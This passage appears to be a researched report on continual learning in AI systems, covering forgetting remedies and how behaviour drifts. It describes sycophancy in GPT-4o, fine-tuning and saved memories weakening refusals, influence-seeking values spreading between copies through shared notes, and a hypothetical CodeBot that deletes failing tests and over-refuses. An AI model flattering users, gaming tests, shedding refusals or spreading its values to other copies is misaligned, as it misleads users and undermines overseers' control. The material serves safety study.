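| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
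| 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.013 | 0.615 |

This result depends heavily on the importance estimates. If the program gave both weights the average importance, 5.05, both would stop at about 0.17 when $\lambda = 1$. The old loss would be 0.138 and the new loss 0.697, both higher than with EWC.

EWC works better in this example than in a real network because the penalty here equals the old loss exactly. In a real network, the old loss is not exactly quadratic, and the weights interact, whereas EWC treats each weight separately. Its approximation usually gets worse as the weights move further from $\theta^*$, as they do over a long series of updates.

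EWC has fairly low overhead. It stores a copy of the old weights and one importance value for each, and it adds no delay when people use the model. But it does not work reliably. *Physical AI* (2026) cites experiments on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks, in which EWC was worse than ordinary full fine-tuning at both retaining earlier skills and learning new tasks.

The size of an update is a poor guide to its effects here too. In *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in gynaecological scans, a lower learning rate reduced average weight movement by about 16% but left forgetting almost unchanged, at 0.6383 in one case and 0.6384 in the other.

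### Separate and sparse parameters

Engineers can also keep new learning out of the weights that old tasks use. They might freeze CodeBot's base model and train one low-rank adapter for Java and another for Go, so that training the Go adapter cannot change the Java one. Chen and colleagues think such designs can nearly eliminate forgetting. Storage grows with each new module, and users may notice a small delay.

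The system still has to select the right adapter for each request, and a wrong choice looks just like forgetting to the user. Keeping adapters separate also blocks useful transfer, so what CodeBot learns about handling errors in Go will not improve its Java. If every new lesson goes into one adapter instead, later lessons can overwrite earlier ones, and the adapter can interfere with the base model's abilities whenever it is attached.

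Lin and colleagues tried a much finer division. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one middle layer with a memory of one million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The network reads only 128 slots for each token, but training every slot it read for a new fact still caused forgetting, because some slots are also used for grammar or general knowledge.

They therefore borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. Let $c_i$ be the number of times the model uses slot $i$ on the new material, and $n_i$ the number of batches of general text, out of $B = 1{,}000$, in which it uses that slot. The slot's score is

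$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} \cdot \log\frac{B+1}{n_i+1}$$

If a slot appears in all 1,000 background batches, the second factor in its score is $\log(1001/1001) = 0$, so its score is zero however often the new fact uses it. If it appears in only nine, that factor is $\log(1001/10) \approx 4.6$. The program updates the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using several paraphrases of each. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate question-answering test, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with a single LoRA adapter, but by only 11% with sparse updates. The sparse updates taught the model at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods did.

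These large percentages are of a small number, since the ordinary model scored only 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions with the gentlest training settings. The main comparison also used different optimisers (the programs that turn gradients into weight updates) for different methods, though sparse updating still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same one. The bigger limitation is probably that the experiments taught only facts, and looking up a document already works well for those. Lin and colleagues hope the method will let coding agents improve with experience, but they did not test this.

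A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to pretrained models, which would make the technique easier to adopt. Sparse updates again taught new facts with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught the models little and badly damaged their performance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The trade-off between stability and plasticity remained, and it varied with the task and the method for scoring memory slots.

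### Training on the model's own outputs

A newer approach leaves all the weights trainable and changes what the model trains on. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate answers someone else wrote. In *on-policy* training, the model produces its own answers and learns from feedback on them. Most reinforcement learning is on-policy, including the policy-gradient method Cursor uses for Tab.

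Suppose programmers ask CodeBot to add up a list of numbers. It writes a correct loop 70% of the time, correctly calls a built-in function 20% of the time, and writes faulty code 10% of the time. If training only rewards correct code, CodeBot can drop the faulty answers and keep the same balance between the others, giving 78% loops and 22% function calls. If it instead learns to imitate a team that always calls the function, it stops writing loops altogether. Both versions of CodeBot are always right, but the second has changed much more.

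The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the size of such a change. With $\pi_0$ for the old probabilities and $\pi$ for the new ones, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is about 0.11 for the rewarded CodeBot and 1.61 for the imitating one. The rewarded CodeBot's divergence is the smallest possible for any change that removes all the faulty answers.

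In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that this explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model with seven billion weights on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with each method, varying the settings, to compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. On the language tasks, they measured forgetting with six established tests of general abilities. Reinforcement learning left earlier performance nearly unchanged, whereas SFT improved performance on the new task only while substantially reducing it on old ones. The difference was largest in mathematics.

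The researchers then looked for something that would predict forgetting, using a small image-recognition network that they could train many times. KL divergence from the old model to the new one, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, even when the researchers weighted them by Fisher importance, as EWC does. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. This is useful because engineers can monitor KL divergence during training without any data from old tasks.

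Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a smaller KL change causes less forgetting or is only correlated with it. For the small network, they worked out which correct labels would require the least KL change and trained it on those labels with SFT. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, they also compared training methods with and without wrong answers as negative examples. The on-policy methods forgot less either way, which counts against a rival explanation by Lai and colleagues that learning from negative examples reduces forgetting.

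This is good evidence that the choice of training answers matters more than the choice between reinforcement learning and SFT. But Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large KL change on a new task disrupts old knowledge, and they have not tested the relationship on the largest models.

Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and often engineers have only examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around this by using one model in two roles:

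1. The *student* sees a task and writes an answer.
2. The *teacher*, a slowly updated copy of the same model, sees the task together with an expert's example.
3. For each token in the student's answer, the program compares the two models' probabilities and moves the student towards the teacher.

The teacher and student are almost the same network, but the teacher can be much better because it has the example in its context. On the tool-use task, the base model solved 42% of problems without an example and all of them with one. The teacher was also closer to the base model than an SFT-trained model was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

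The table gives results for a model with seven billion weights. The last two columns give the average score on the six tests of general abilities, which was 65.5 before training.

| New task | Score before | After SFT | After self-distillation | General abilities after SFT | General abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
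| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation did better on every new task and lost at most one point on average, but it lost more on following instructions. After chemistry training, its score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8. SFT did far worse, at 35.3, but a 7.5-point drop in this skill is still serious for anyone trying to control the system.

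When the researchers trained one model on all three skills in sequence, self-distillation largely preserved the earlier skills, while with SFT, performance on each skill fell once training on the next began. Self-distillation could also teach facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, against 80% for SFT. A model that was given the right article instead of being trained on it scored 91%, so self-distillation did slightly worse than a good document store would.

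Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes roughly four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a model with three billion weights, which was not good enough at learning from examples in its context to be a useful teacher. The student sometimes also picked up odd phrases, such as "Based on the text" at the start of an answer when nobody had supplied a text.

Training a model on its own outputs also risks *model collapse*, where the model deteriorates because it repeatedly learns from generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes this from forgetting, where new tasks interfere with old ones. Rewards and expert examples bring in outside information, but feedback loops can still cause problems. In the self-distillation experiments, training became unstable when the current student served as its own teacher, so the method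 uses a slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher.

### Forgetting when the weights stay frozen

Kang and colleagues show that a system can still forget when its weights are frozen and it learns through notes and instructions. They study the whole harness around the model, including the rules that select which memories, tools and skills it uses. Updating any one part can change how the others work. For example, if CodeBot retrieves the five most relevant notes for each request, a new note about billing could push "invoices in euros" into sixth place, and CodeBot would stop using the old note even though it is still in the file.

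In one system, a model proposes a change to the harness after each round of experience. A separate evaluator then tests the changed harness on current tasks and on a set of *anchors*, which are saved cases from earlier tasks. The evaluator accepts the change only if performance on the current task improves enough, the outputs are valid, and no more than $b$ anchors go from success to failure. Setting $b = 0$ allows no such failures, while $b = \infty$ removes the limit.

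Kang and colleagues tested four settings of the limit $b$ on a series of question-answering and reasoning tasks, with 80 anchors from each earlier task. Average forgetting rose from 0.39 percentage points at $b = 0$ to 1.22 at $b = 1$, 2.00 at $b = 3$ and 3.45 with no limit. Final accuracy was highest at $b = 1$, at 63.5%, compared with 61.3% at $b = 0$ and 60.1% with no limit. Allowing no failures probably blocked some useful changes, and it didn't eliminate forgetting because the anchors are only a sample.

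The best limit is unlikely to be the same for every system. On a similar series of tasks with a newer model, a strict limit of zero gave 70.7% accuracy and 0.27 points of forgetting. Removing the limit raised accuracy to 76.1% and forgetting to only 0.40 points. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, removing the limit raised average success only from 61.7% to 63.0%, but forgetting rose from 2.6 to 10.9 points, most of which an operator would have missed by watching only the overall success rate.

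*ESCROW* (2026) provides some evidence from company data. It describes a method for maintaining AI agents that work within company policies, and tests two versions by replaying feedback from a production system over four successive 15-day periods, with 210 cases in each. One version kept cases that earlier rounds had resolved and used them when writing and checking later changes, while the other discarded them.

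Without the saved cases, the share of old cases that the agent could solve within a set number of attempts fell from 0.857 to 0.7, because later changes brought back problems that earlier ones had fixed. Keeping the old cases did not noticeably reduce learning from new ones. But these results come from an offline replay of two months of data from one system. In deployment, the agent's changes would also affect which cases it met next.

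Factories are another test case because their products and equipment change over the years. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for systems that inspect manufactured parts, arranges several public datasets into sequences of tasks. Performance depended on both the order of the tasks and the type of detector. The benchmark does not include changes in inspection hardware or quality standards, so a method that retains earlier tasks well on it might still fail on a production line.

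### What retention gives a designer

A designer who has tested CodeBot wants the test results to stay valid as it learns. Limiting forgetting helps with this, and it also helps preserve safety training, which updates can erode. But most of these methods preserve the system's earlier behavior in general, including behavior nobody wanted.

Methods that limit forgetting can also preserve unwanted behavior, such as CodeBot's habit of deleting failing tests. EWC treats the weights behind this habit as important if the old data contains many examples of it. A KL limit discourages any large change in what CodeBot tends to do, so it protects the habit along with the good Java. The self-distillation work by Shenfeld and colleagues provides some evidence of this resistance to change. They found it difficult to turn a model that answered directly into one that first wrote out its reasoning, even though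 they wanted that change.

Replay and anchors give the designer more choice, because people can read the saved cases and decide which to keep. CodeBot's engineers could remove the examples of deleted tests from the replay buffer and keep the other Java examples. But someone would first have to recognise the habit, and removing its examples would only stop training from reinforcing it. The habit would remain in the weights until a further update changed it. Strong protection for old behaviour makes such an update harder, and it also makes it harder to deliberately remove outdated or unwanted knowledge.

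## How behaviour drifts as a system learns

*Behavioural drift* is a gradual, unintended change in what a system tends to do. For example, CodeBot could keep all its skills from January to July, with no fall in its Java and Go scores, but start agreeing with programmers it used to contradict and carrying out some requests it used to refuse. In Pacchiardi and colleagues' terms, forgetting lowers a capability, while drift shifts a propensity. Tests of skill can miss drift entirely, and some drift even improves the scores, because an agent that never refuses completes more tasks.

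The distinction isn't entirely clear-cut, because a model learns during training to refuse harmful requests, so losing that habit is in one sense forgetting. But if CodeBot can still explain why a piece of malware is dangerous and writes it anyway, its tendency to refuse has changed even though it has kept the knowledge.

An attacker can cause drift deliberately, for example by sending a long series of innocent-looking chemistry questions that each slightly weaken a model's refusals. Ordinary use can also cause drift. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and becomes worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. Most of the causes below involve no attacker, which makes them harder to screen out.

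### Ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models with four to eight billion weights on four ordinary datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that succeed, averaged 36.7% over the four stages for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B. In a related experiment, Qwen2.5-7B started at 2.1% and Llama-3.1-8B at 3.2%.

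Part of this loss was intentional, because the researchers put the general instructions first to reduce excessive refusals. The figures therefore probably overstate the loss that an arbitrary series of harmless datasets would cause. The rates also varied a lot between stages. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, since Qi and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken safety training.

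One explanation is what Ji and colleagues call *elasticity*. A model first learns from an enormous collection of text, most of which has nothing to do with safety, and later from a much smaller set of examples of good conduct. Further training tends to pull it back towards what it learned from the larger collection. The conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which Jack Morris turned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b back into something like a plain text predictor by training it on a small sample of web text.

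Peng and colleagues add that a model behaves safely while its weights stay within a certain region, which they call a safety basin, and that safety drops abruptly at the region's edge. If so, CodeBot could go through many updates with no visible effect on its refusals and then lose most of them in the next one, so a steady test score would be weak evidence that the next update is safe.

Models that set their own exercises show the same decline. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternately invents coding problems and solves them. All the models became less safe. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps, it fell gradually. They also tested an agent that operates a computer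 and practises on tasks it has recently failed. Before this practice, the agent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards it did neither.

### Narrow training that spreads

Training can also change behaviour on tasks very different from the training examples. In the best-known case, *emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in contexts unrelated to code. Similarly, a habit CodeBot picked up from careless programmers might affect how it answers questions on other subjects. But Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, so their result gives little indication of how often ordinary use would supply enough bad examples to cause this.

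A less serious case offers better evidence about a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

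OpenAI's staff compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common under those instructions, they also increased by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent.

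OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain goblins.
2. The model produces goblins more often.
3. Engineers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The next round of training makes goblins more likely still, whatever personality the user has chosen.

When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress these mentions.

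This is OpenAI's own account, and the company doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. The comparison with and without the Nerdy instructions is still fairly good evidence that they spread. A slight increase in CodeBot's tendency to skip tests could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to count than goblins because engineers would have no single word to search for.

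### Learning from approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

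According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Let $q$ be the quality of an answer, $a$ the approval it gets from users, and $w$ the weight that training gives to approval:

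$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,a$$

A candid answer has quality 0.8 and approval 0.5, while a flattering one has quality 0.5 and approval 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and quality has weight $1 - w$, the candid answer scores $0.8 - 0.3w$ and the flattering one $0.5 + 0.4w$. The candid answer scores higher when $w$ is 0.3, but training favours flattery once $w$ passes $3/7$, or about 43%, even though neither signal has become less accurate. Several small changes to the weights could have the same effect, even if each looked harmless when engineers tested it separately.

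OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, and the company published no comparison that removed one change at a time. It said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

User ratings reached GPT-4o through a training run rather than continuously, and people then decided to release the result. The usual tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday, two days after the release, staff could see the problem. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A CodeBot that updated itself on programmers' approval would also be rewarded for pleasing its users,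 but nobody would decide whether to release each update unless its designers added that step.

### Memories of success

All the changes described so far require changes to the system's weights. But an agent with frozen weights can also drift if it saves notes about its work, because those notes enter the context of later tasks. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats this reuse of experience as both the reason to build such agents and the source of their additional safety burden.

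Shao and colleagues let SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a standard set of software repair problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter, presumably because it tried and failed.

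In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and their ratings. They gave seven models these histories and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, strong models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had earned good ratings before, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent, whose history showed good ratings for reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the result shows how models can misread a biased record but not how often real records are biased like this.

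Agents can also accumulate bad tools. In the same study, agents that wrote tools and saved them for later created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. When the researchers offered the agents outside tools that looked useful but contained malicious code, the agents failed to reject them nearly 93% of the time.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found a similar result in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, but they used different agents and tests, so their study is not a strict replication. They studied seven models that saved experience only from harmless tasks. At each step of a new task, the software retrieved the three most relevant entries. The attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests. The table gives results for four of the models, using memories that the researchers collected in advance and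 then left unchanged.

| Model | Harmful browser tasks, before and after | Agent safety tests on the web, before and after | Harmful household tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |

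When the agents kept adding memories during use, attack success rose early and stayed high. Retrieving more memories raised it further, even though each one was harmless. Safety continued to decline in longer experiments that ran beyond 800 steps.

GPT-4o's attack success rate on the browser tasks rose from 37% to 51% with memories it collected during use. Long contexts can make models less reliable whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues also tested it with extra system instructions of the same length in place of the memories. The rate was then 38%, which is good evidence that the content of the memories matters. A stricter control might have used irrelevant memories, because instructions differ from memories in kind as well as content.

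The researchers read through the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and concluded that the memories mostly taught agents how to carry on with a task, not when to stop. For example, a note on how to light a stove becomes unsafe when someone asks the agent to start a fire. However, not all of these cases are drift. In 38.9% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, the memory mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. The agent had previously been "safe" because it failed to produce a usable plan. The memory made it more capable, which shows up in the attack success rate as a loss of safety.

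When Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the experience from harmless ones, records of the agent refusing largely prevented the rise in attack success. But the agent then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too much. If CodeBot saved the note "I declined to write this network scanner", it might later refuse to help a security team as well as a criminal.

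False memories may also be a risk. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites EAL-Bench, a benchmark on how false memories of authorisation can lead an agent to take unauthorised actions. A false note that the team lets CodeBot deploy code without review would matter far more than a false note about currency. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes experiments on misevolution through memory and tools, which suggests that risk assessments are beginning to cover the topic regularly.

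Some quotable figures on drift come only from a simulation. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows in which several agents work together, and used no data from deployed systems. In the simulation, nearly half of the agents had departed from their original task by 600 interactions, and workflows that had drifted succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures depend on what the simulation assumes about drift. Some of the reported harms are also partly true by definition, since drifting workflows are reported to need more human intervention, but Rath's index of drift already includes how often humans have to intervene. The paper's limitations section refers to observation windows of up to 18 months, but those months were also simulated.

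Rath's explanation of drift is still a useful hypothesis. An agent's outputs become part of its later inputs, so one needlessly long answer makes another more likely.

### Arguments about changing goals

The experiments above mostly showed a change in habit. In their post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues argue that learning after release could also change an agent's goals. They describe three ways this could happen. They support all three with analogies and a few suggestive cases, but no experiment that shows the whole process.

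The post argues that before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad conduct and add examples of good conduct. After release, an agent learns from whatever job it has and is rewarded for results. Similarly, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. As a possible early example in AI, the post cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Jobs that last for weeks might also push an agent to plan around distant outcomes.

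Subramani and colleagues do not expect every job to have this effect. They also think better training of a model's character may make that character hard to override, and that bounded updates would limit the change. The analogy with human workers seems reasonable as a warning, but it can't show how strong the effect would be in a language model.

Reflection is a more speculative route to drift. Richard Ngo describes *value systematisation*, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A person might begin with ordinary moral intuitions and become a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. In an AI agent, the process might start when two goals conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, and the agent ranks one above the other. It might also start when the agent meets situations where people have no clear preferences, or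 when it changes its view of what exists, for instance if it values conscious welfare and then concludes that consciousness is an illusion.

Developers may encourage some of this drift. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on its core values and come to endorse them. An agent that keeps learning can save what it concludes from such reflection and act on it later.

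The weak point is the step from questioning a method to questioning a purpose. CodeBot has good reason to ask whether rewriting a module will help fix a bug, but that does not obviously lead it to ask why it should fix bugs for this company. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this step is "less obvious" and that several other researchers disagree with them about what would trigger a change in values. They also think some systematisation would be good, since human moral progress has sometimes worked this way.

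Goals could also pass between copies of a system. If a hundred CodeBots share a memory file, one copy can write a note that influences the other ninety-nine. Alex Mallen argues that this favours values that seek long-term influence. A copy with such values has a reason to write notes that make later copies share them, while a copy that only wants to finish today's task does not. Influence-seeking values could therefore become more common even if they start out rare, and Mallen thinks most of them are dangerous.

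People have already spread something similar. Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that persuaded users to post "seed prompts" online so that others could bring up the same persona. Subramani and colleagues note that in the documented cases of models trying to influence other models' training, the models were playing characters that valued their own survival, so it is unclear whether an ordinary coding assistant would do the same. Overseers might also catch the spread if they can read the notes.

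The three routes could reinforce one another. An agent could pick up a bad tendency at work, turn it into a general goal through reflection and pass it on. But the full chain is less likely than any of its steps, and no one has measured the probability of any step.

### Holding a model to its earlier behaviour

The most direct remedy for drift is to penalise it during training. Chen and colleagues give a general formula for *continual alignment*, which means updating a model to fit current preferences while preserving good behaviour it has already learned:

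$$J_t = P_t + \lambda D_t - \gamma H_t$$

In this simplified version of their formula, training minimises the total, $J_t$. The first term, $P_t$, is the model's error on what people prefer now, at stage $t$. The second term is $D_t$, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from its behaviour at earlier stages, weighted by $\lambda$. An optional third term rewards the use of stored records of past preferences, $H_t$, weighted by $\gamma$. COPR limits the change in behaviour by using targets from earlier stages, CPPO adjusts how strongly reinforcement learning favours new behaviour over old, and LifeAlign adds a memory of past preferences.

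A lot depends on which earlier version the second term refers to. Let CodeBot's tendency to agree with programmers be 0 at release, and suppose that their feedback always pulls it towards 1. If the penalty is nine times as strong as the pull and holds each version to the one before, with both growing as the square of the distance, every update closes a tenth of the remaining gap:

$$\theta_t = 0.1 + 0.9\,\theta_{t-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_t = 1 - 0.9^t$$

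The tendency reaches 0.65 after ten updates and 0.88 after twenty, although no single update moves it by more than 0.1. If the penalty always uses the original release as its reference point, the tendency stays at 0.1 indefinitely. That prevents this kind of drift, but it also holds back any change the designer wants, unless they move the reference point.

Chen and colleagues point out that existing methods mostly address *alignment forgetting*, where good behaviour fades. They offer much less for *alignment conflict*, where new preferences contradict old ones and someone has to decide which should take priority. If programmers in one company want CodeBot to follow orders without comment and an older policy requires it to warn them about security flaws, changing $\lambda$ only shifts the compromise. The formula also doesn't measure whether the current preferences are worth satisfying, and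 in the GPT-4o case those preferences included users' ratings. The area lacks a dedicated benchmark for such conflicts, so there is little basis for comparing how methods handle them.

### Choosing the training examples

Bach and colleagues try to avoid the damage by leaving out the examples that cause it. They suspected the examples with the largest gradients, where the model's own answer differs most from the one it is supposed to learn. To test this, they trained models on different selections of 3,000 examples from the same 15,000 harmless ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, 12.7% with a random selection and 5.8% with gradients near the middle. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. All the selections were the same size, so training on less data cannot explain the difference.

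The examples with large gradients were often questions with very short answers, such as classification tasks, where a chat model would normally write several sentences. Training on them left the model closer to its original text-predicting version and further from the aligned one, which fits the elasticity explanation. However, the direct evidence for that explanation is modest, because the link between the size of an example's gradient and whether that gradient points back towards the original model was weak and appeared in different parts of the two networks.

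In practice, the method goes through each batch of training examples as follows:

1. The program calculates the model's error on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the average. About 68% remain.
2. It calculates the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. It trains on the examples closest to the median gradient, using a fifth of the batch by default.

The next table shows attack success rates for the four-dataset sequence described earlier, averaged over the stages. Lower is better.

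| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Penalty on KL divergence from the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Adapters kept from overlapping (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Small gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

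Small gradients protected refusals best, but performance on the new tasks was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with medium ones. On HarmBench, a broader set of attacks, medium gradients reduced Llama's rate from 27.8% to 5.0%.

Methods for preventing forgetting do not reliably prevent drift. EWC, which protects weights that matter for old tasks, helped one model a lot but barely helped Llama, and on HarmBench it did slightly worse than no protection. The KL penalty made little difference to any of the three. This is somewhat surprising, because Shenfeld and colleagues found evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting. One possible reason is that a model can stay close to its old answers on ordinary tasks while its answers to harmful requests change.

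Selecting examples by gradient requires no safety data, which makes it attractive for a system like CodeBot. But it needs 51% more computation, and it slows drift without stopping it. Llama still ended up with an average attack success rate of 18.3%. The researchers tested models of up to eight billion weights on four fixed datasets, which differ greatly from months of live feedback.

The filter can also make the system harder to control, an effect the experiments did not measure. A large gradient often means that the model is confident in an answer that the example treats as wrong, so the filter is likely to remove engineers' corrections of confident mistakes. Engineers would probably need to exempt their own corrections from the filter, and those corrections might then weaken refusals.

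### Repeating character training

Safety training normally comes last, just before release, but a system that learns from its users is trained further after that. Subramani and colleagues suggest that developers could address this by repeating a little *character training* throughout deployment, perhaps every day before they put the updated model back into service. Character training teaches a model to act consistently as a particular kind of assistant, with stable values and manners. If a day's work pushed CodeBot slightly towards pleasing programmers, that night's training would push it back.

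The remedy only covers what the training material covers, and nobody writes material about a quirk such as the goblins until someone notices it. Subramani and colleagues themselves say that a system which is good at learning new skills may not be equally good at learning better conduct. Cost is another difficulty. Chan describes the reinforcement learning used for alignment as too large and expensive to repeat, and asks her audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute. A small daily course costs much less than full alignment training, but each of the 500 models would need its own course and a check that it had worked. Nightly training would also do nothing about notes in a memory file, which are loaded back into the context the next morning.

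### Protecting core beliefs

Chan proposes protecting some of what a model has learned more firmly than the rest. She takes the idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured a person's beliefs as a web. Beliefs at the edge are in contact with experience and change easily, while those near the centre, such as the rules of logic, have support from many other beliefs, and people give them up last. Chan also puts fundamental values at the centre. CodeBot's belief about which library version a team uses would be at the edge, and its commitment not to deceive the team near the centre.

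Chan's slides suggest several ways to make core values harder to change than other beliefs. Training could replay examples of core values more often than other examples, or use EWC to protect the weights behind them. Engineers could also put core beliefs in a separate module that learning never changes. Chan cites research suggesting that neural networks may already learn in layers, with some "beliefs" harder to change than others. She presents these ideas as questions for other researchers and reports no experiments. The results from Bach and colleagues are some evidence against relying on EWC, although a version that measured importance on examples of good values rather than ordinary tasks might do better.

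Chen and colleagues describe a similar design for language models, with safety rules in frozen layers and preferences about helpfulness in small adapters that can change. They call it promising, but existing methods do not separate the two. Engineers would have to find or create a part of the network that holds the safety rules and little else. The goblin case suggests that this is hard, because a style that OpenAI rewarded under one set of instructions also appeared without those instructions.

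Even a perfect mechanism for protecting a system's inner beliefs would also protect any mistakes the designers put there. Chan asks how anyone can ensure that these beliefs are the "right" ones. Suppose CodeBot's core includes "never reveal a customer's data", and training has made it apply this rule so broadly that it refuses to tell customers what it has stored about them. Under EWC with strong protection, the penalty that keeps users from eroding the rule also makes it harder for an engineer to correct it.

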